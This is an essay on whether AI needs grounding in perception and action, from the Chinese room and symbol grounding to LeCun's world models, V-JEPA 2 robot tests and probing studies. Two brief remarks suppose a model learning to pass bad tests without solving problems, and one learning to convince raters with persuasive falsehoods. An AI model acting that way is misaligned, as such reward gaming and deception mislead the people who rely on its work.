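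### Searle's Chinese room

Searle made the best-known argument about meaning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It was originally an argument against the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands, not an argument that understanding needs a body. His example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this was not stated in the story.

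Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows rules in English to choose which symbols to hand back, using only their shapes. The papers contain stories and questions, though he doesn't know this, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running such a program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

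Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks. When a laptop imitates an old games console, the whole imitation is inside the laptop, but the laptop's own operating system still can't read the console's games. Something inside the man might likewise understand Chinese when he does not. Searle finds this absurd because, he says, the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, but his critics dispute that claim.

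The "robot reply" is that if the computer were put inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, the robot would understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, according to which a word refers to a thing because a chain of causes links them.

Searle first points out that the reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of his answers move the legs. He doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. The sensors supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his answer.

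But it may not matter whether the man knows where the symbols come from. Suppose one symbol arrives only when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and the rules then make the arm reach for the hamburger. That symbol is linked to hamburgers whether or not anyone outside interprets it. The man is unaware of the link, but nobody expects a single brain cell to know what it is for either. The robot therefore differs from the original room in a way that could matter, though this doesn't prove that it understands.

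If Searle is right, his Chinese room argument applies to a robot run by a program as much as to a chatbot, so it is a poor argument for giving AI a body. He thought a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. His argument also gives no reason to expect a text-only system to fail at any task, because he assumes from the start that the replies are perfect. Under a definition based on work or test scores, a system could be AGI and understand nothing in his sense.

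### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, turned Searle's worry into a problem that engineers could try to solve. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. The words in a book have meaning only because readers supply it, and he thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer.

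Harnad compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains a word with other Chinese words, whose entries lead to still more. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on a first language and on what they know about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for a learner without either of these, and a program that only manipulates symbols is in that position.

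Only some words need a link to the world. In Harnad's solution, a system first forms copies of what its senses take in, which let it tell one horse from another. It also learns to detect the features that horses share and mules lack, so that "horse" becomes the name of something it can recognise. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise the first zebra it sees. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must learn by other means before definitions can teach the rest.

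Harnad's argument predicts that a text-only system might write an accurate page about mules but be unable to pick one out in a field. His test was whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to.

As a remedy, he proposed combining senses with learning. He warned against simply adding a camera to a finished symbol system, because working out which patterns of light come from horses is a large part of the problem. He suggested using neural networks for this, and a multimodal model that names the animal in a photograph now does much of what he wanted. To pass his test completely, it would also need to recognise things by touch and smell.

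*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded for Harnad's reasons. But the comparison with a dictionary is a little unfair to language models, which are also trained on letters, repair manuals, quarrels and recipes. These contain far more information than definitions do about what people do with things. A more recent thought experiment is about whether any amount of such text could be enough for understanding.

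### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
- A model trained only to predict text encounters the expressions but not the intentions or the things people are talking about.
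- The expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out the relation.

In their illustration, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

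The octopus manages small talk, which mostly needs to be friendly and coherent. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" She may well accept this because she assumes a person sent it. Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to have no useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they asked it a similar question.

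Later models have not matched the predictions about the catapult and the bear. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Llama 3.1, which reads and writes only text, passed as human in 56% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. One likely reason is that the models had read many descriptions of bears, sticks and injuries, while the octopus had overheard only two people.

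Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a language model is far too small to work like Maudlin's lookup table, so it must produce many of its replies from general patterns. This removes the reason for expecting the model to fail, though it doesn't show that the model understands the messages.

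Another of their predictions, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, still holds. A text-only system could not do it either, for the same reason that it could not find Harnad's mule.

The octopus argument also has a limited scope, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict text. They argue that a model trained on a huge amount of Java code, but never shown a program running, could not learn what the programs do. They accept that tests written into the code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could give some of the missing information to a learner able to recognise them. Developers now commonly train models on people's ratings and on the results of running programs, so the argument, taken strictly, does not apply to these models.

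Supporters of this view also cite research on children. In one experiment, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when a person interacted with them, but not when they heard the sounds on television or radio. This suggests that passive video might be a poor substitute for live interaction. The experiment is weaker evidence about AI, because a machine might learn from far more video than any infant could watch.

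### Whether words can refer without direct contact

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject Bender and Koller's first premise. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" could apply to things its users have never imagined, such as a clear glass stamp or one larger than a house. People would recognise these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. A system that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has learned an important part of what "stamp" means.

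They think text can reveal these relations because human concepts produced it, much as a scientist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They think the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H₂O. They allow that perceiving and acting might produce the richest understanding, but they don't think meaning requires contact with the world.

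Relations between words explain a lot, but they don't seem enough to connect words to particular things. Suppose someone consistently swapped the words for left and right in every book in the world. Most people would be "left-handed", Britons would drive on the "right", and everything would still fit together. A reader who had only the books could not tell which version was correct, but a labelled picture of a car in London would settle it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that many coherent networks of concepts are possible, so something else must determine which one fits the actual world.

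*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model's words may refer to things in the world because the model learned them from a community of writers whose words do. Most people have never had contact with the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but they can talk about him because others used his name before them. On this view, a model's word "left" refers to left because the people who wrote its training text could tell left from right.

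Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, since a voice recorder can also repeat Peano's name and nobody thinks it is referring to him. Speakers usually intend a name to refer to the same person that other speakers mean by it, but it is unclear whether a language model has this intention.

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to say what separates a model from a recorder without appealing to intentions. They draw two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things. First, a state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Second, learning or natural selection must have given the state the function of tracking the thing. This function makes mistakes possible. Smoke without a fire isn't a mistake, because smoke has no such function, but a brain cell whose function is to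 detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is in view.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can meet the condition about information through the people who wrote its training text. But learning to predict text doesn't usually give a model the job of being accurate about the world. A model that writes "the Earth is flat" when continuing a post on a flat-Earth forum has predicted well, even though the claim is false. Training on human ratings can change this. Developers tell raters to reward truthful answers, so a false answer counts as a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the internal states of a text-only model can refer to the world after such training.

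Their conditions also exclude some systems with cameras and bodies. CLIP, an image model, learned to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in that training that gives it the function of representing the world correctly. SayCan uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded, so they argue that the robot's body does nothing to ground the model's words. They are more confident that words are grounded for an agent in a simulated room that learned the made-up name "dax" for an object and was rewarded for picking up the right one. They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things.

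The weak point of this argument is that raters can reward only what looks true to them. Training might therefore give the model the function of convincing raters, which a persuasive falsehood would fulfill. Training on programs and mathematical proofs that software can check avoids this problem, but these cover a small part of what people talk about. The case that a system's words refer to the world is stronger if its training depends on actual outcomes, whether or not the system has a body.

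Reference is also not enough for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what achieving reference is worth if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that it is, and their own example supports their caution, since a brain cell can represent an edge without understanding anything. But if they are right that a text-only system's words can refer to things, critics can't dismiss those words as meaningless just because the system has never seen anything.

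Specialists disagree about whether understanding needs contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also cites Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' internal states rather than through thought experiments.

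### Thinking as an activity of the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a different assumption, that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. He later used the term "skilled coping" for acting well without rules or deliberation. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver does it by feel while talking. Dreyfus denied that the experienced driver was following the same rule unconsciously. He thought most everyday intelligence works like this, and that people's bodies and needs make some things stand out as important. For example, people notice a chair as somewhere to sit because they have legs that bend and get tired.

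Dreyfus expected machines without such a body to misjudge what matters in situations their builders had not foreseen. His criticism was effective against programs made of hand-written rules, which did struggle with common sense. Much of that criticism does not apply to language models, because they learn from examples. He later argued that a neural network would also have to have humanlike needs and a humanlike body to generalise as people do.

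This argument is weaker for a model trained on text, because text records what people with bodies found worth mentioning. Such a model can learn that tired people look for chairs. Text is less useful for learning skills that people can't put into words, such as judging how tightly to grip a wet glass, so Dreyfus's prediction seems more likely to hold for them.

Rodney Brooks reached a similar position by building robots at MIT. Earlier robots usually built an internal model of their surroundings, made a plan and carried it out. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that a robot could do without a central model because it could use its sensors to check the world directly. In his robots, simple layers that ran at the same time connected sensing to action, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering.

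His group's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of the robot found a can and lined the body up with it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and Herbert would take it away as if the robot had found it. The parts coordinated through their effects on the world, without any shared description of a can.

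Brooks's approach predicts that a system developed entirely on text will cope badly in a real room, where things move while it is still deciding what to do. He also argued that evolution spent far longer on perception and movement than on language, so language and reasoning should be fairly simple once a machine can perceive and move. But language models wrote good essays before robots could reliably tidy a house, so machines can acquire much of language without first learning to move. Brooks could reply that the models learned from people who had already mastered movement, but that would explain where the models' ability came from without showing that they lack it.

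Brooks's early robots are also only weak evidence that intelligence can do without internal models. He aimed for something like the intelligence of an insect, and the first versions had no conventional memory or learning. Dreyfus himself complained that they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Planning next week's meetings without any internal representation would be much harder than collecting cans without a model of the office, impressive as that is.

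Embodied cognition is the broader view that thinking depends on the body and its actions, as well as on the brain. Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Cincinnati, applied it to language models in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023). He argued that human thinking belongs to living, social animals, and that things matter to people because they have to survive. Nothing matters in this way to a language model, which can write a good warning about thin ice without being at risk of drowning.

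This difference is real, but it doesn't clearly predict a task that the model will fail, since a bored instructor might give an equally good warning. Chemero's argument is most persuasive as a reason not to treat language models as theories of the human mind, which was largely his purpose. If Chalmers is right that "pure thinkers" without senses are possible, human thinking may depend on a body even though not all thinking does.

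### What cameras or a robot would change

Adding hardware would answer some of these arguments but not others:

| Argument | Would cameras be enough? | Would a robot be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No | No |
| Harnad | For things it can recognise by sight | Yes, with the right senses and training |
| Bender and Koller | Partly, if training links pictures to words | Yes, if it also learns what people mean |
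| Dreyfus | No | Only with a body and needs like a person's |
| Brooks | No | Yes, if it can act quickly enough |
| Chemero | No | Not unless it had something to lose |

Searle distinguishes running a program from having the causal powers of a brain, and Chemero distinguishes machines from living things. Both describe differences in kind, but neither difference is between text and the physical world. A household robot could act in the world without having a brain's causal powers or being alive. Harnad, Bender and Koller, and Brooks identify missing abilities that engineers could supply, and the multimodal models of 2026 already have some of them. Dreyfus's requirements fall between these two groups, because engineers could build a humanlike body but might not be able to give it humanlike needs.

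For a definition of AGI, what matters is whether a system without contact with the world would fail at something. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) includes grounding among 23 constraints on general intelligence, and counts a property as necessary only if a system without it could not become competent in some significant range of tasks. This is a sensible standard. It supports requiring sight if AGI must be able to recognise objects, and a robot if AGI must be able to handle them. It doesn't support requiring either for proving theorems or drafting contracts, unless a system that has only read about the world makes mistakes in that work that a system with more direct experience would avoid.

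## The case that human-level AI must learn from perception and action

Yann LeCun expects systems that have only read about the world to fall short of people, whether or not their words have meaning. He accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code, but The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and handling things, so a system that learns only from text will lack abilities that any child has.

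The claim that human-level AI must learn from perception and action is about how to build AI, so it doesn't determine what counts as AGI. The claim is almost certainly true of skills like catching a ball, but much more doubtful for desk work.

### What a four-year-old has seen

In his slides for a Brown University lecture, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table, when any ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher without training. He argued that children learn from a different source of data, which is larger than people assume.

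| | Large language model | Four-year-old child |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments) | 16,000 waking hours of sight |
| Rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second |
| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through that much text, yet the child has taken in slightly more data by age four. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made the same comparison at a Paris conference in July.

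The exact totals don't matter much. If each nerve fibre carried half a byte a second, the child would overtake the model at about six instead of just after three. The difference in the amount of language is more striking. A child who heard 250 words a minute for every waking minute would have heard 240 million words by the age of four, about 1/80,000 of the model's 20 trillion, and real children hear far fewer. Something else must help them learn to talk. Sight may help, but so may evolution, which LeCun's comparison leaves out because it covers only data received after birth.

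A bigger problem is that LeCun's method counts bytes regardless of how much information they carry. An hour spent looking at a blank ceiling adds 7.2 billion bytes to the child's total, the same number as 1.6 billion words of text. Ordinary scenes carry more information, but most of what the eye takes in is nearly the same as a moment earlier.

An experiment in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper by LeCun's colleagues at Meta, illustrates this. Increasing the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised the model's average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point. In a separate comparison, selecting YouTube scenes that resembled the videos in several standard datasets, including some used in the tests, added 1.4 points. Repetition is still useful, as a defender of LeCun could point out, because a child who has watched a thousand things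 fall has learned more than one who has watched a single fall. But this means the value of the data depends on what it shows, which a byte count can't measure.

People who are blind from birth are another difficulty for the comparison, because they receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still reach full human intelligence. Each ear connects to the brain through roughly 30,000 nerve fibres, so at LeCun's rate hearing would supply only about 3% as much data as sight. Their example shows that a mind can develop without the visual data on which LeCun's total depends. It doesn't show that text is enough, because blind children also learn from touch and from moving around.

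Many leading models train on images and video as well as text, and video is plentiful. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and Nvidia trained its video generator Cosmos on 20 million. When Assran and colleagues tried both on a robot arm, neither came close to clearing a dinner table. A shortage of video therefore doesn't explain any ability these models lack and children have. LeCun's proposal is more about what a model learns to predict, and whether it learns what actions do.

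### Predicting a summary of what comes next

A language model predicts the next word by giving a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a car might turn left or right, a model that has to produce one frame with the smallest average error will draw a faint car in both places. LeCun's early experiments with video prediction produced such blurry pictures. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to produce every detail, down to individual blades of grass.

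LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. Training on a video goes roughly like this:

1. The software hides patches of a clip.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible part into a long list of numbers, known as a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses this to guess the representation of the hidden patches.
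4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the guess closer to the target.

In symbols, training minimises

|P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|,

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, E′ is its slow copy and P is the predictor. The bars mean the total difference between the two lists of numbers, counted only at the hidden positions.

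It helps the encoder to record the path of a ball, but not details that the predictor could never get right, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Leaving out unpredictable details makes prediction easier, but the method could also lose important ones, such as the brief flash of a warning light.

The encoder could also produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Engineers call this collapse. In V-JEPA 2, the slow copy helps prevent it because E′ is a running average of earlier versions of E, and training never adjusts it directly.

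The method also weakens LeCun's comparison with the child, because it discards so much of the picture. If a good learner should ignore most of the bytes that reach its eyes, the total number of bytes is a poor measure of how much it could learn from them.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

A model can learn from video what usually happens next, but a robot needs to predict what its own actions will do. For this purpose, LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of what the system does.

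Assran and colleagues built a model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions by adding a new predictor to V-JEPA 2 and leaving the encoder unchanged. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of people remotely controlling a robot arm. Each frame came with seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its angle and one for its grip. The action was the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and the action. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, with no labels to distinguish them.

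The finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans by searching. A person gives it a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns the photograph and the current camera image into representations. The software then tries 800 random actions in the model, checks which should bring the scene closest to the goal, and samples new actions near the best. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action and the process starts again with a new camera image. Planning each action takes about 16 seconds.

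Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model, on ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
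| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that watching video can reduce the amount of robot data a system needs. V-JEPA 2-AC used only 62 hours from a larger robot dataset. Octo learned from more than a million robot recordings and then trained further on that full dataset, but still did worse. However, Octo dates from 2024, and the comparison did not include newer models such as π0.5.

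The results are also less precise than they look. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25%, although placing a box requires grasping it first. The researchers gave the system one goal photograph for grasping and three for placing: the object in the hand, the object near its destination and the final position. That difference may explain part of the gap, and with so few trials, so may chance.

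People did much of the planning by supplying those three photographs. In the tests with published timings, the search looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand by no more than about 13 centimetres. LeCun's slides describe a far more ambitious system that plans a trip from New York to Paris by breaking it into getting to the airport, finding a taxi and walking down to the street. V-JEPA 2-AC can't break up a task like this. Its prediction errors also build up over longer plans, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

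The same paper tests LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is a mistake. With Cosmos as the world model, planning one action took four minutes, and the arm never picked up an object and placed it. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Because Cosmos was slow, the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many actions per round as V-JEPA 2-AC. The result shows that planning with Cosmos was impractical for a robot on their hardware, but not that a video generator could never plan well.

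LeCun contrasts this kind of planning with agents built on language models. In his lecture, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This now seems too strong, because GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and planned several moves ahead, which requires predicting what each move will do. A more defensible claim is that language models are worse at predicting physical outcomes, such as whether a cup will tip over when a gripper touches its rim.

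### AMI Labs and spatial intelligence

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In the same article, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warns that the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. Michael Rabbat, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, leads its work on world models.

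The April slides include a newer JEPA system called LeWorldModel. It prevents collapse by pushing the encoder's outputs toward a bell-shaped distribution, so that different scenes can't all get the same numbers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that research released in late May by people close to LeCun found current models to be brittle. LeCun said at Brown that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

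Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and the founder of World Labs, also thinks that AI needs more than language. Her company aims to build AI with "spatial intelligence", the ability to represent how places and objects look and behave in three dimensions. The case for it is that text can leave out spatial details. For example, a written description of a crowded kitchen might list everything on the counter without making clear whether a tray would fit between the kettle and the wall.

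World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data. It can reconstruct a scene from a few photographs and generate up to a minute of video from a chosen camera path. World Labs wants to use such models to create imaginary places and to simulate places where robots can train. LeCun warns in his slides that world models should not be video generators. Atlas shows that a model can generate convincing video, but such video may still be a slow or unreliable guide to what a robot should do next.

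PAN 2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, combines the two approaches. It predicts a change in an internal representation and then turns the result back into video, so people can compare its predictions with real events. In WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the university's president, Eric Xing, compares learning practical skills from text to learning to swim from theory alone. The same comparison applies to learning from video, since nobody learns to swim just by watching others.

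### Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a separate argument in which a system's own actions matter more than its senses. They argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly through reinforcement learning to get far beyond what people already know. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards.

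Their first reason is that human data is limited. Companies have used or will soon use most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A system that learns from its own attempts can keep producing new data as it improves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

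Silver and Sutton also argue that human ratings limit how well a system can perform. When a person rates an answer before anyone has tried it, the model learns to do what the rater expects to work, and the rater may give a low score to a better idea. In their example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a more useful reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake. They call this a grounded reward because it measures what happened after the system acted, though it can still come from a person.

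Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn over months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation, and to build world models from their own experience. They point out that a system trained 300 years ago to imitate human reasoning would have learned Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond it, scientists had to make predictions, run experiments and change their minds when the predictions failed.

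This argument is more about *superhuman* AI than human-level AI. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", and an AI could match most people without overturning a theory of physics. But some of the abilities they ask for are ordinary human ones. A new employee remembers last month's mistakes and does the job differently, while GPT-5 could not store any new long-term memories by the standard of *A Definition of AGI*. A definition of AGI based on learning new tasks would also require something like this ability to learn from experience.

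The argument doesn't require a body. AlphaProof's only environment was a proof checker. Reinforcement learning on computer tasks therefore meets part of Silver and Sutton's demand, and they cite it as a sign that the shift has begun. When a model writes a program, runs it and sees a test fail, the reward depends on what the program did rather than on a rater's opinion of the code. An agent that learns to use websites by clicking on things also learns from its own actions.

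It meets only part of the demand because most of these tasks are short and the model's weights usually stop changing after release. Software can't check whether a manager gave good advice to an unhappy employee, whose reaction might take months to become clear. People also write many of the tests, so a model can learn to pass a bad test without solving the problem.

V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't meet the demand either, although it controls a real robot arm. It learned from recordings of actions people had chosen, and it doesn't learn from its own mistakes, such as dropping a cup. This would trouble LeCun less than it would Silver and Sutton. In his slides, he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, and to use reinforcement learning only to correct the system when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result.

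The disagreement matters most for physical skills, because physical experience is slow and expensive to collect. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to match AlphaProof's 100 million proofs. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, but someone would have to pay for the robots and any damage they caused. Simulators can make the attempts cheaper, though Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems trained in simulators did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. LeCun's approach would avoid most of the time and expense if a system could learn nearly everything from video and needed only a little experience of acting. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to pick up cups with 62 hours of robot data, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how much data a robot would need to clear the whole table.

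## What text-trained models represent of the physical world

Text contains a lot of indirect information about the physical world. For example, a guidebook that keeps mentioning Dover just before the ferry to Calais gives readers some idea of where the two towns are. A model trained to predict text might therefore learn roughly how the world is laid out and how things in it behave, or it might learn only which words tend to follow which, like Bender and Koller's octopus. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart in familiar situations, but only the first could plan a route that nobody has described, so researchers have looked inside trained networks to see what they have learned.

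### Probing and intervention

A neural network turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the numbers in a series of layers. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read one property from the activations. To look for geography, they run thousands of place names through the model, record the activations, and train the probe on the true coordinates of some of the places. Then they test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, just computes a weighted sum:

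latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where the *a*s are the activations and training sets the weights *w*.

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it. A complicated probe may also compute the answer from simpler information in the model. Researchers partly guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network, or by training it on shuffled answers to see how much it can memorise.

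In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes to match. Suppose a probe of the activations indicates that the lamp in a story is off. If researchers alter the activations until the probe indicates "on", and the model then writes that the character can see, the model was using that information. This is stronger evidence than probing because it tests whether the information affects the output, though only for the output that researchers check.

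### A board inside a game-playing model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Their model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves such as "C5", with no description of the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

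The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. At best, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26%.

Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for positions that can't arise in a legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model could not have seen those positions in training, so it must have been computing its predictions from something like a board.

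Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards.

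Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas a novel leaves many physical details of its scenes unspecified.

### Colours and cities

Colour is a harder test because a text-only model has never seen any. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT and two other models trained on text had similar activations for the names of similar-looking colours. It measured similarity between colours using a standard system that gives each colour three coordinates, so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people.

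For 18 common colour words presented in sentences, the best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of about 0.25 with human vision. Ignoring ties, this means that for two randomly chosen pairs of colours, the model's judgement of which pair is more alike matches human vision about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A linear probe did much better. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in the colour coordinates than it did after the researchers shuffled the colours. But a simple count of which words appear next to each colour word scored 70 to 72 on the same measure, so even a simple model can pick up much of this information from text. Probing also doesn't show that the models use the colour structure they contain.

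In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of text-only models, represents where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location.

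| Size of Llama 2 model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Similar probes recovered when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out. Locations in New York were the hardest to recover, probably because the places were more obscure and few people write about where a particular school in Queens is.

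Part of the world map could come from the probe rather than the model. If a model represented only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probe many times, leaving out one country each time. For the largest model, the typical error rose from 7% to 16%, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model itself had learned geography.

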